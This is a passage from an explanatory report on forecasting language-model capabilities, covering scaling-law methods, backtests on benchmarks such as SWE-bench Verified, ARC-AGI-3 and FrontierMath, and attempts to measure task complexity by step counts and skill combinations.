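Averages are easier to forecast partly because independent errors tend to cancel out. If 25 tasks each have an independent error of 10 points, the error in their average is about 2 points. Errors that the tasks share, such as those from a wrong estimate of the new model's loss, don't cancel.

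Averaging also smooths out the jumps. In the table of invented tasks, the average score is 30 percent for the small model, 50 for the medium one and 70 for the large one. A straight line through the first two averages predicts the third exactly, even though the gains on single tasks are almost uncorrelated. But you couldn't tell from the averages alone that task B was about to jump from 2 to 50 percent. To predict that, you would also need to know that the tasks follow the same curve in a known order, which a ranking of skills is supposed to tell you.

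Epoch AI's method requires models to have already made some progress on a test, so tests that every model still fails need other methods. Task B's scores of 0 and 2 percent fit both a steep curve that reaches 50 percent at the next model and a shallow one that reaches 5 percent. Once a few models have scored in the middle of the range, far fewer curves fit.

### An early forecast from GPT-3

Backtests have a weakness because the researchers already know the hidden scores when they choose a method. Lukas Finnveden's *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020) doesn't have this problem, because he published his curves before the models they would be tested on existed.

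Finnveden used the benchmark scores of the eight models in the GPT-3 paper. He grouped the benchmarks into 11 categories and rescaled the scores so that guessing counted as 0 and the best achievable result as 1. When he plotted the scores against loss, those in most categories rose at similar rates. The main exceptions were arithmetic, unscrambling words, and ANLI, a set of questions people wrote specifically to fool language models. Scores on these stayed flat before they began to rise.

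He then fitted straight lines and S-curves. He expected the straight lines to be too optimistic above 90 percent, and the S-curves, if anything, to be too pessimistic. He used both because it's hard to tell from noisy data where an S-curve will bend until there are many points past the bend, and he didn't have that many. He drew no straight lines for the three exceptions, since their scores clearly weren't following one, and no S-curve for ANLI.

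*PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"* (2022) added PaLM's scores to an earlier graph without refitting its S-curves. The average score was right on the trend, as were reading comprehension and common-sense reasoning. SuperGLUE, a collection of language tests, was above the trend, while question answering, sentence completion and puzzles about what a pronoun refers to were below it. As in Epoch AI's backtests, the average was easier to predict than the individual results.

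Finnveden was cautious about this success. His average gave every category equal weight, which he called arbitrary, and he had to estimate PaLM's loss because Google hadn't reported it. PaLM's developers also claimed to have improved their methods since GPT-3. If they had, PaLM should have beaten a trend based on size and data alone, so merely matching it could mean that his curves were slightly too optimistic.

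### Predicting loss first, then accuracy

A developer can train small models just to make a forecast, which outsiders usually can't afford. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, did this for two models from the Allen Institute for AI. One had 7 billion parameters and about 4 trillion tokens of training text, and the other had 13 billion parameters and 5 trillion tokens. They trained 16 small models with the same design and mix of data, in four sizes from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, with four amounts of text for each size. All 16 together took about 1 percent of the compute of the two large models. (The "ladder" in the title is this series of model sizes, and has nothing to do with a ladder of skills.)

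The forecast has two steps. The first predicts the task loss, which measures how improbable the model finds the correct answers to the test, per byte of text. The formula is

L(N, D) = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that would remain however large both became. The second step converts task loss into accuracy with an S-curve:

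accuracy = a / (1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))) + b

Here L₀ is the loss at the middle of the curve, k sets its direction and steepness, and a and b set its height. The researchers fitted both formulas separately for each test. They had only the 16 finished models to fit the first formula, but could also use copies saved during training to fit the second, which gave them about 1,400 data points.

| Test | 7B, predicted | 7B, actual | 13B, predicted | 13B, actual |
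|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 48.4 | 49.0 | 51.3 | 51.6 |
| PIQA | 81.2 | 82.0 | 82.1 | 83.0 |
| Social IQa | 58.7 | 59.9 | 59.9 | 61.6 |
| HellaSwag | 82.5 | 81.3 | 85.3 | 83.2 |
| CommonsenseQA | 75.7 | 72.6 | 77.6 | 74.1 |
| OpenBookQA | 44.2 | 49.4 | 44.9 | 48.6 |
| ARC-Easy | 76.6 | 84.6 | 77.2 | 87.2 |
| ARC-Challenge | 51.5 | 61.9 | 52.7 | 63.8 |

On the first four tests, the forecasts were within about 2 points of the actual scores. On the other four, they missed by 6.9 points on average. The forecasts were worst on the two ARC tests because the errors in the two steps added up. The first formula predicted too high a loss, and the second gave too low an accuracy for any given loss. Scores on these tests also varied more between neighboring saved copies of a model, so the targets were less stable.

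These are impressive results for 1 percent of the compute, but Bhagia and colleagues had removed some of the hardest cases in advance. They left out two tests from the suite they drew on, BoolQ and Winogrande, because scores did not rise steadily among the small models. They also avoided the usual format, in which a model picks a letter from a list of options. Models can't do that until they have several billion parameters, so the small models would all have scored at chance. Instead, they computed the model's loss on the text of each option and counted the option with the lowest loss as its answer. If the two excluded tests count as failures, the method worked well on four tests out of ten.

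### How many tasks have a clean trend

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) found a similar fraction in a larger set. They re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues, who had reported that performance could be predicted from loss but had mainly shown this for averages. When the tasks were considered separately, only 18, or 39 percent, improved along a smooth line, even with a suitable transformation of the loss. Among the other 28, scores on some tasks fell as models improved, or rose and then fell. Others had no visible trend, were too noisy, or jumped suddenly.

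The 39 percent isn't a success rate for forecasts, because some of the tasks counted as irregular may still be predictable. A task whose score jumps along an S-curve counts as irregular, but Epoch AI's method could forecast it once the rise had begun. A task with a somewhat noisy trend may also allow a forecast good enough for many purposes. The count is better read as a reason to check a task's data before assuming a simple trend.

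The shape of a trend can also depend on how researchers set up the test, which better curve fitting won't solve. In the same paper, Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that appeared in two studies and highlighted three where the trends differed. On CommonsenseQA, scores rose and fell in one study but followed a clean line in the other, which gave the models more answer options. On BoolQ, one study seemed to show no trend, but only because its models covered a narrow range of loss. The trend was easier to see with a wider range.

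The text used to measure loss matters too. The researchers compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama, on CoQA, a test of conversational questions. The RedPajama models did better at a given loss when loss was measured on C4, but the C4 models did better when it was measured on computer code. So two people with the same models and test scores could disagree about which training text was better.

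*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) offers a partial explanation. It cites work by Mayilvahanan and others in which models with the same training data and the same loss had similar capabilities, even when they differed in size and design. Bhagia and colleagues controlled the data for all their models, so they met the condition of having the same training data. Someone forecasting next year's models from this year's cannot meet it, because developers keep changing the training data. Lourie and colleagues add that their results describe current practice, and that scaling laws for tasks may become more reliable as methods improve.

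### A forecast for January 2026

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, published in February 2025, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues forecast how well models would do on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems reported in Python software projects. Their forecast can now be checked against later models' results. For each problem, the model has to change the code so that it passes tests the model can't see. The model works as an agent, which means that a surrounding program, called a scaffold, lets it run commands and edit files over many steps.

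Companies had mostly stopped publishing how much compute they used, so the forecast relied on release dates. The researchers fitted a straight line to predict the best models' ratings from those dates. The ratings came from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. The researchers then used an S-curve to convert ratings into benchmark scores. In backtests on six other benchmarks, the typical error for the best models was about 9.5 points, compared with 12.5 when they predicted scores directly from dates. Some of these backtests looked only two months ahead, so they were weak evidence about a forecast for the following year.

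The paper makes separate forecasts for a simple scaffold that the researchers wrote and for the best published scaffold. At the time, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33 percent of the problems with the simple scaffold and 62 percent with the best one.

| Forecast | Predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score in January 2026, simple scaffold | 54% | about 77% |
| Score in January 2026, best scaffold | 87% | about 81% |
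| Date of 90%, best scaffold | March 2026 | by April 2026 |
| Date of 90%, simple scaffold | January 2028 | by September 2026 |

Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, scored the 81 percent. According to There's AI For That's *SWE-bench Verified*, a list of scores that developers reported for their own models, Claude Opus 4.7 was the first to score above 87 percent, in April 2026. So this forecast was 6 points too high, or about three months early. Assuming no progress beyond 62 percent would have given a forecast 19 points too low. The forecast of 90 percent around March 2026 was even closer, if Inside Job's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) is right that Claude Mythos Preview had scored 93.9 percent by April. But the researchers' 95 percent interval ran from October 2025 to September 2027, which was wide enough to make a miss unlikely.

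The forecast for the simple scaffold was much less accurate. Simon Willison, a programmer, charted the results on his blog for a version of the benchmark in which models use only a basic command line. Claude Opus 4.5 led with 76.8 percent, 23 points above the forecast. By September 2026, Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) listed Claude Opus 5 at 97 percent with a similar minimal scaffold, about sixteen months before models were predicted to reach 90 percent.

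These scaffolds weren't identical to the paper's, which had extra tools and a limit of 50 messages, so the comparison is approximate. But the forecast implied that the best scaffold would still add 33 points in January 2026, and by these figures it added about 4. One likely reason is that developers began building models that reason at length before answering. Pimpale and colleagues had fitted their curves mostly to models from before OpenAI's o1, which works this way, and they warned that such models might make their forecasts too low. The top result on Willison's chart did use a high setting for this kind of reasoning.

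### When the test itself changes

In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it would no longer rely on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the benchmark as increasingly contaminated, meaning that problems or their solutions had appeared in training data. The company had also audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently. According to Useful Machines' summary, 59.4 percent had serious faults in the problem description or the tests, and some tests rejected correct solutions.

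Contamination raises scores without any gain in skill, while bad tests lower them. About 82 of the 138 problems were faulty, which is 16 percent of the whole benchmark. If an honest programmer could pass none of them, the highest honest score would be about 84 percent. Claude Opus 4.5 scored just below that, while the forecast was 87 percent. Pimpale and colleagues had assumed that scores could reach 100 percent, which may be one reason their forecast for the best scaffold was too high.

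But later models scored well above 84 percent. A model that scores 97 percent fails only 15 of the 500 problems, so it must pass at least 67 of the faulty ones. Perhaps many of the faults don't stop a good programmer from passing. The models may also have seen the original fixes during training, in which case the last part of the rise partly reflects memory. We can't tell from the scores alone how much each explanation contributes. The forecast can therefore be fairly accurate about the published score and still be a weaker guide to programming skill than it seems.

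A published score depends on who runs the test. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* uses only 484 of the benchmark's 500 problems. Epoch AI switched to a much improved scaffold in February 2026, so its earlier and later scores aren't directly comparable. It now labels the benchmark "Flawed". Vals AI has stopped running the benchmark on new models because scores are so close to the maximum.

OpenAI recommended a harder replacement, SWE-bench Pro. The top score on its public problems rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months, and OpenAI has since audited that benchmark for similar faults. Forecasters who switched to it had to start again with little past data, and had less than a year before the top score had covered most of the scale.

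## Can a skill be forecast while models still fail at it?

When researchers replace a benchmark that has become too easy with a harder one, forecasters often have only near-zero scores to work from. Scores on two recent benchmarks rose from near zero to nearly perfect in about a year or less.

### Two tests that left the floor quickly

ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. People can solve all of the games, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a report by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark. FrontierMath Tier 4, from Epoch AI, is a set of research-level mathematics problems.

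| Test | Date | Best score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.50% | at release |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | 30.16% | |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | 62.7% | Standard harness |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | 99.9% | Provider Adapter harness |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | about 5% | original 50 problems |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | May 2026 | 48% | before the correction |
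| FrontierMath Tier 4 | September 2026 | 97.6% | corrected set of 43 problems |

The first two ARC-AGI-3 scores come from ARC Prize's earlier reports on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 5. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that FrontierMath scores rose from about 5 percent to 97.6 percent. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra achieved all the September scores.

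Suppose a forecaster in March 2026 wanted to predict the July score on ARC-AGI-3. The forecaster drew a straight line in logits through the 0.50 percent and the score of a model from four months earlier. If the older model's true score was 0.4 percent, the line gives 0.6 percent for July. If it was 0.1 percent, the line gives 2.5 percent. To predict 30 percent, the forecaster would have needed to know that the older model's score was about 0.006 percent. A benchmark of ordinary size can't distinguish these older scores from each other or from zero.

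The same method did much better once scores had begun to rise. A line through the March and July scores gives 60 to 66 percent for September 3, depending on which day in March it starts from, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent. Some of that accuracy is luck, since the line is based on only two points. But on FrontierMath, a line through the earlier scores of 5 and 48 percent gives about 74 percent for September, far below the actual 97.6 percent. Part of the difference may be due to a change in the test. Epoch AI replaced the problem set in June 2026 after finding errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems.

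The harness, this benchmark's scaffold, affects the score at least as much as several months of progress. ARC Prize's Standard harness carries forward only the notes a model saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the difference between 62.7 and 99.9 percent to the change of harness, and adds that ARC Prize revised five metrics after the launch. OpenAI had noticed the effect in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) describes one game in which no model on the leaderboard got past the first level. With retained reasoning and compression switched on, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels.

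So a model that scores near zero may lack the skill, or it may have the skill but be unable to use it under the test's conditions. Newer scores are ambiguous in the same way. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). A day later, TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that it was the first model to reach 100 percent on ARC-AGI-3. That is 0.1 points above the September score on one harness and 37 points above the score on the other.

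### Counting rare successes

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, measure success rates too small for an ordinary test by asking each question again and again. A language model can choose each token at random according to its probabilities, so repeated attempts at a question give different answers. Their method, PassUntil, has four steps:

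1. Draw an answer from the model and check it.
2. Keep drawing until r answers have passed, where r is 1 or 2, or until a limit of about 100,000 attempts.
3. Divide r by the number of attempts.
4. Average the result over all the questions.

A model that first succeeds on its 400th attempt gets a score of 1/400, or 0.25 percent, for that question. This estimate is rough, and with r = 1 it is too high on average, because an early lucky success raises it more than a late one lowers it. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000 on every question, the average estimate would be about 7 in 1,000. The bias matters less for forecasting than it may seem, because the researchers predict one PassUntil score from others, which are also biased upward.

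Their formula uses the same conversion as for GPT-3's addition scores, with the negative logarithm of the score as a power law of model size:

PU(N) ≈ e^(−c · N^(−α))

Here PU is the PassUntil score, N is the number of parameters, and c and α are fitted constants. If the formula holds, a plot of log(−log PU) against log N is a straight line, which the forecaster can extend to a larger model.

Hu and colleagues trained two series of models on different mixtures of text. They fitted the formula to models with 0.03 to 1.5 billion parameters and predicted the score of one with 2.4 billion. They increased the amount of text in proportion to model size, so the largest model took about 2.6 times the compute of the next largest. They tried one curve for a whole test, then a separate curve for each question, because success rates approach 100 percent on easy questions while they are still near zero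 on hard ones. Where the small models almost never answered a question correctly, they predicted the loss on its correct answer and converted that into a success rate, using the relationship between the two that they had found on easier questions.

| Test | Actual score | Predicted, one curve | Predicted, curve per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, series 1 | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% |
| HumanEval, series 2 | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% |
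| Date Understanding | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
| Emoji Movie | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

HumanEval contains short programming problems, and Emoji Movie asks which film a string of emoji represents. The 0.05 percent error given in the paper's abstract is from the first row. The errors in the last column for the other rows are about 3, 2 and 19 percent of the actual scores. An error of 19 percent is still good for a score of a quarter of a percent, which would round to zero on most tests. But the 2.4-billion-parameter model still failed at nearly everything, so none of these forecasts involved predicting a jump to competence.

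The researchers also found tasks that the formula doesn't fit. They tested eight BIG-Bench tasks in which the examples in the prompt follow unusual patterns. On five of them, the plot curved toward faster and faster improvement, so a straight line fitted to the small models would have underestimated the large ones. GPT-3's scores on three-digit addition curved similarly. On the other three BIG-Bench tasks, the smallest models sometimes failed all 100,000 attempts, and the researchers left these tasks for later work.

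Hu and colleagues prove that, under their formula, progress on a task with many steps slows down if each step improves at its own steady rate. The easy steps improve quickly at first, and then the hardest step holds the whole task back. Since this is the opposite of the bend, they suggest instead that a network may contain two or more mechanisms for the same task, and that a better one takes over as models grow. A curve based on this idea fits the data more closely, but the researchers call their check of it superficial. If the idea is right, early success rates describe a mechanism that larger models will stop using, and extra sampling would not fix the forecast.

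PassUntil also needs a test that models can't pass by guessing. On a four-option question, a model that knows nothing succeeds within a few attempts. On Emoji Movie, the researchers had to remove films whose titles are common words, such as "It", because a model could guess them. The attempts must be cheap, too. One full run of GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, at its highest reasoning setting with the Standard harness, cost ARC Prize about $26,000, so 100,000 runs would cost about $2.6 billion.

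### Teaching the task to weaker models

Finetuning means training a finished model further on examples of one task. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* that finetuned models start to succeed at a task at a lower level of general capability than models that only see a few examples in the prompt. Finetuning on more examples lets even weaker models start to succeed. The researchers use this shift to estimate how capable a model must be to succeed without finetuning.

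They describe a score with a line that is flat, then rises from a corner:

score = A · max(E(D) − L, 0) + B

L is the model's loss before finetuning, B is the floor, and A is the slope after the corner. E(D) is the loss at which scores begin to rise when the model trains on D examples. It follows a second formula:

E(D) = k · (log D)^a + C

The forecaster finetunes many weak models on different amounts of data and fits all the constants together. They then put the number of examples in an ordinary prompt, perhaps five instead of several hundred, into the second formula to forecast the loss at which models will need no finetuning.

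Snell and colleagues tested this with OpenLLaMA, a public series of models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. They finetuned only copies of the 3-billion model saved during training, none of which did noticeably better than chance when prompted, and used the larger models to check the forecast. Their four tests were MMLU, the word problems in GSM8K, the common-sense questions in CommonsenseQA, and CoLA, which asks whether a sentence is grammatical. On all four, the predicted loss was within 0.1 nats of the true one. (A nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural.)

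To test how early the forecast could have been made, the researchers repeated it without the best of the 3-billion-parameter copies. On MMLU, they could predict the point of emergence using models with 4.3 times less compute than the first model past it. The figure was 3.9 for GSM8K, 2.3 for CoLA and 1.9 for CommonsenseQA. The GSM8K figure is somewhat generous, because a forecast from slightly better models narrowly missed, although one from still better models succeeded. For comparison, the paper cites OpenAI's report of predicting GPT-4's performance from models with 1,000 times less compute, but on tasks where small models had already begun to improve.

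Another experiment in the paper shows how much compute an error of 0.1 nats can represent. It used APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. Meta's LLaMA 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters solved 0.04 percent of them, and the 70-billion-parameter model solved 0.16 percent. Snell and colleagues predicted that scores would begin to rise at a loss 0.15 nats below that of the largest model. They estimated that a model would need about 325 billion parameters to reach that loss, with a range from 250 to 500 billion. So 0.15 nats corresponds to a model 4.6 times as large. By the same conversion, an error of 0.1 nats would put the size wrong by a factor of nearly three, though the errors on the four tests were often well below that limit.

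Checking the APPS forecast would require training a larger LLaMA 2 on the same data. The forecast also has no date, and a developer who added more code to the training text would probably see scores start to improve at a smaller model size. Training data made a difference on MMLU, where a second OpenLLaMA series, trained on different text, rose above chance earlier than the first. The method correctly predicted this from the 3-billion-parameter models.

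Snell and colleagues leave open why finetuning moves the point at which a skill emerges. It may speed up a change that more pretraining would have caused anyway, or it may bring out a skill the model already has. They also warn that finetuning on one task may help less with work that combines many skills, such as agent tasks.

### Estimating one score from others

A model that fails one test has usually made measurable progress on others. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto use that progress to supply the trend that the failed test lacks. They collected the scores of 77 public models from 21 families on eight common benchmarks, and looked for a few underlying numbers for each model that could reproduce the whole table. They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that varies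 most between models, then the next one, and so on. The first combination, roughly an average of all the benchmarks, accounted for nearly 80 percent of the variation, and the first three together accounted for about 97 percent. The researchers interpret the other two as reasoning and programming.

Within each family of models, the first number rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, but some families get more out of the same compute than others. Ruan and colleagues therefore forecast a harder task from the three ability numbers, not from compute:

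score = h · σ(β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α)

The S values are the model's three abilities, σ is an S-curve, and the researchers fitted the remaining constants. For most tasks, they fitted the curve to 47 models that used no more compute than the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA 2, then tested it on 30 stronger models. The tasks included four that Wei and colleagues had listed as emergent. The typical errors below are the square roots of the paper's mean squared errors, in points out of 100.

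| Task | Error, forecast from abilities | Error, forecast from compute |
|---|---|---|
| Unscrambling words | 6 | 11 |
| Questions in Persian | 6 | 14 |
| Three-digit subtraction | 11 | 25 |
| Two-digit multiplication | 10 | 35 |

The researchers also published their formulas in May 2024 and report that the forecasts held up when they checked them in September against 20 models, most of them newly released. The largest comparison was with Llama 3.1, whose 405 billion parameters are 58 times as many as those of the 7-billion-parameter model used as the cutoff for the fit. On AgentBench, a collection of tasks for agents, a curve fitted to weaker models predicted the scores of GPT-4 and Claude 2 to within about 1.5 points, though a test on two models doesn't prove much.

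This method reaches much further than the others because it uses the new model's scores on ordinary benchmarks, which exist only once someone has trained the model. The preregistered test therefore showed that a new model's score on a hard task can be predicted from its scores on easier ones. To predict when models will reach a given score on the hard task, a forecaster also has to predict the easier scores.

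Ruan and colleagues say that the weaker models they used to fit the curve often scored only slightly above chance, which is enough to show where the curve begins to bend. On the arithmetic tasks, so many of the weaker models were already nearly perfect that the forecast would have been trivial, so the researchers lowered the compute limit to a quarter of its original value. In March 2026, when the best score on ARC-AGI-3 was half a percent, a forecaster would have seen very little of the bend.

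### Fitting easy and hard questions separately

Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, object that earlier methods usually include models past the threshold in their fit. They used only models below it and looked for changes in performance that a flat average hides. They ran 56 models on MMLU and other multiple-choice tests, and sorted the questions by how well the weaker models did on each. They measured performance by the squared difference between 1 and the share of probability that the model gave to the right option, instead of counting right answers.

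On the hardest questions, models got worse with size before they got better. For example, on a question about how heat doesn't flow according to the second law of thermodynamics, small models gave the correct option the lowest probability. One of the two options they rated most likely would have been correct without the word "doesn't". On the easiest questions, models improved, got worse for a while, then improved again. Below the threshold, these opposite trends roughly cancel out, so the average score stays flat. It rises sharply once scores on both groups are improving.

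Wu and Lo divide the questions into three groups by difficulty and drop the middle one. They fit a second-degree polynomial to the hard group and a fifth-degree one to the easy group, both as functions of the logarithm of compute, and extend the two curves past the threshold. They then average the curves and convert the result into accuracy to get the forecast. On MMLU, the forecast starts at about 3 × 10^22 operations and covers the larger models they tested. It turns upward where the scores did, while an S-curve fitted to the same weak models misses the rise. Wu and Lo present these comparisons as graphs, so readers have to judge the errors by eye.

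This comes closest to predicting a jump from flat scores alone, but the researchers made several choices after seeing the results. They picked the threshold by looking at where accuracy takes off, which a real forecaster couldn't do. They also allowed only even polynomial degrees for the hard group and odd degrees for the easy one, because they had seen both groups improve past the threshold. The forecasts were poor with a degree of 7 for the easy group, or 4 or 6 for the hard group. The forecast held up under most changes to the cutoff, but on MMLU the fifth-degree version failed with an earlier cutoff.

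Sorting questions by difficulty may also distort the results. One question in MMLU's easiest group asks roughly what share of Americans favored the Social Security Act in 1935. Small models probably got it right only because they happened to favor the correct letter. If many "easy" questions are like that, the dip in the middle of the easy curve may partly occur because models stop favoring the correct letters by chance.

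### Watching for a precursor during training

A developer training a model may want to know when a skill will appear in that run. Howe tried to predict this for induction, the copying skill that the Pythia models learned abruptly. The attention head that attends to the previous token forms before the skill does, so Howe's method issues its forecast when this head reaches a set strength.

Howe trained 30 small two-layer transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on an artificial language, using identical settings and different random seeds. They acquired induction after 5,650 to 7,400 training steps. Runs in which the precursor appeared earlier also tended to acquire the skill earlier, with a rank correlation of 0.977. The median warning was 975 steps, or about 15 percent of training. An alarm based on the model's loss had the same correlation but gave only 50 steps of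 warning, so it was mostly detecting the skill as it arrived. Howe used half of the runs to set a forecast interval 300 steps wide, which contained the true time in all 15 of the other runs.

To test for false alarms, Howe trained models that couldn't learn induction, either because their training text contained no repetition or because they had only one layer. The alarm went off in none of these 15 runs. Howe then built a language in which looking at the previous token also helps with ordinary prediction, and the alarm went off in all 10 runs that couldn't learn induction. Howe removed these false alarms by sounding the alarm only if the model was also starting to copy slightly better at the same moment. In the runs that learned induction, this version gave a median warning of 1,900 steps.

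The time between the precursor and the skill depended on the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the parameters. Halving the rate more than doubled that time. The ratio of the precursor's step to the skill's step was more stable, with a median of 84 percent across 80 runs. If the precursor appears at step 5,000, the skill should follow at about step 5,950, and Howe's interval runs from 5,550 to 6,800. In a final test with a new learning rate, the interval contained all five results.

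This is a single-author preprint about one skill in very small models, and Howe says it doesn't establish anything about the largest ones. The precursor does appear before induction in three families of public models with up to about a billion parameters, but each configuration has only one run, which is too few to tell whether the timing is predictable. Nobody knows a precursor for most of the skills that worry policymakers. A company that trains a single large model also can't measure the usual delay, because it has no similar runs to compare, and can't count false alarms, because it has no runs without the skill. Howe recommends creating runs without the skill by removing the training text that the skill depends on.

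### What the forecaster must already have

| Method | What it requires | Reach of the tested forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| PassUntil (Hu and colleagues) | Smaller models of the same series, cheap attempts, a test that guessing can't pass | 2.6 times the compute |
| Finetuning (Snell and colleagues) | Weak models that the forecaster can retrain, and training examples for the task | 1.9 to 4.3 times the compute |
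| Ability numbers (Ruan and colleagues) | Scores of many models, some of them above the floor | Much larger models, once their other scores are known |
| Easy and hard questions (Wu and Lo) | Answer probabilities of many models on a multiple-choice test | Models past a threshold chosen in hindsight |
| Precursor (Howe) | Access to the network during training, a known precursor, comparable earlier runs | About the last sixth of the way to the skill |

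Most of these requirements are easier for a model's developer to meet. An outsider can't retrain GPT-6 Astra or watch its attention heads during training, and may not have access to smaller models in the same series. The method of Ruan and colleagues is the exception, since it can run on published scores.

A developer could choose twenty skills that its current model lacks, use finetuning to estimate the loss at which each will appear, and rank them by that estimate to forecast which will come next. The forecast would cover only the next model or so, and skills whose estimates lie within 0.1 nats of each other could easily appear in a different order. Still, the ranking would not depend on anyone's opinion about which skills are complex.

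All twenty would have to be on the list from the start. Snell and colleagues could estimate when a larger LLaMA 2 would begin to solve APPS problems because the problems, a way to check the answers, and training examples already existed. Their method can't forecast a skill that nobody has named, because there are no problems to sample answers to, no examples to finetune on, and no results to fit.

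## What makes one skill more complex than another?

A complexity measure should be able to rank skills by some property of the task itself, without test problems or training examples. Researchers have tried measuring how many steps a solution takes, how many simpler skills the skill combines, how rarely it helps to predict training text, and how demanding a rater judges the task to be.

### Counting steps

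*Faith and Fate* (Dziri et al., 2023) represents a task as a graph in which each node is a small calculation and each arrow leads to a later calculation that uses the result. The "number of steps" can then mean either the total number of calculations or the length of the longest chain in which each calculation depends on the one before. Adding four numbers one after another takes three additions, all in one chain. Adding them in pairs and then adding the two totals also takes three additions, but the longest chain has only two. The total matters because an error in any step spoils the answer. The longest chain matters when a model has to answer without writing out its work, because its network has a fixed number of layers in which to do one step after another.

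For a family of similar tasks, a step count supports a precise forecast. By the p^L formula, a model that gets each step right with probability p has an even chance of completing L steps when

L ≈ 0.69 / (1 − p)

If errors are independent, a model that makes an error on 1 percent of steps has about a 50 percent chance of completing a 69-step solution without one. Halving the error rate doubles that length to 138 steps. A forecaster who can extrapolate the error rate can therefore predict when models will manage longer solutions than they can now.

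In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, the player moves a stack of disks to another peg, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for N disks has 2^N − 1 moves. Each extra disk roughly doubles the length, so by the formula the error rate must be about half as high.

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee and colleagues (2025) tested models on this puzzle and similar ones, adding disks, checkers, blocks or passengers to increase the difficulty. They compared models that reason at length before answering, such as DeepSeek's R1, with similar models that don't, such as DeepSeek's V3. The ordinary models did as well or better on small puzzles, the reasoning models did better on medium ones, and both kinds scored zero on the largest. Shojaee and colleagues conclude that reasoning delays the collapse but that both kinds of model face the same fundamental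 limit.

A small, constant error rate would also make accuracy collapse on the Tower of Hanoi. A model that gets 99.9 percent of its moves right would solve the puzzle 77 percent of the time with 8 disks, 36 percent with 10, and 2 percent with 12. The drop to zero is therefore weak evidence of a limit on reasoning.

Step counts did worse at comparing different puzzles. Models that correctly wrote out long Tower of Hanoi solutions failed at river-crossing puzzles with much shorter solutions. In these puzzles, several pairs of people must cross a river in a small boat, and a rule restricts who may be left with whom. Three pairs with a two-seat boat need 11 crossings, while a five-disk Tower of Hanoi needs 31 moves. A simple rule gives every move in the Tower of Hanoi, but a legal move in the river crossing can lead to a dead end. The solver therefore has to look ahead, and the number of moves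 in the final answer doesn't include this search.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a reply that its human author says Claude Opus mostly wrote, objects that some of the puzzles had no solution and that some correct answers were too long for the models to write out. A solution for 15 disks has 32,767 moves, or more than 300,000 tokens at ten tokens a move. These are good objections to the claim about reasoning, but they don't make the number of steps a good measure of complexity. The three-pair puzzle does have a solution, and the reply concludes that solution length "poorly predicts problem difficulty".

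The reply also recommends accepting answers in more than one form. A model could then answer with a short program that prints all 32,767 moves, which would take perhaps a dozen steps to write. So a task has a definite number of steps only once someone fixes the method, the tools and the form of the answer. A forecaster can fix these for sums or stacks of disks of different sizes. It is much harder to count the steps in writing a persuasive letter or repairing a program, and harder still to make the two counts comparable.

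### Counting skills that have to work together

Another measure is the number of different skills that a task requires at once. It has the most developed theory of these measures, which Arora and Goyal (2023) present in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*. They illustrate it with a well-known sentence about councilmen who refuse demonstrators a permit "because they feared violence". To work out who feared violence, a reader has to resolve a pronoun, understand a cause, and know something about demonstrations.

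Their argument depends on three assumptions:

1. Understanding any passage takes k skills, which nature draws at random from a long list.
2. Multiple-choice questions can test this understanding, and a model's average loss on them closely tracks its excess loss.
3. Excess loss falls as a power law when models and training data grow.

Excess loss is the part of a model's loss that a perfect model would avoid. The theory defines a model's competence at a skill as its success rate on passages that need that skill. It works without a list of the skills or an explanation of what combining them means.

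Arora and Goyal then work out how loss limits the share of passages a model misunderstands. Let δ be the loss on a passage's questions, averaged over all passages. They count a passage as misunderstood if the model's loss on its questions is at least 1/2. At most a share θ = 2δ of passages can be misunderstood, because otherwise the average loss would be higher than δ.

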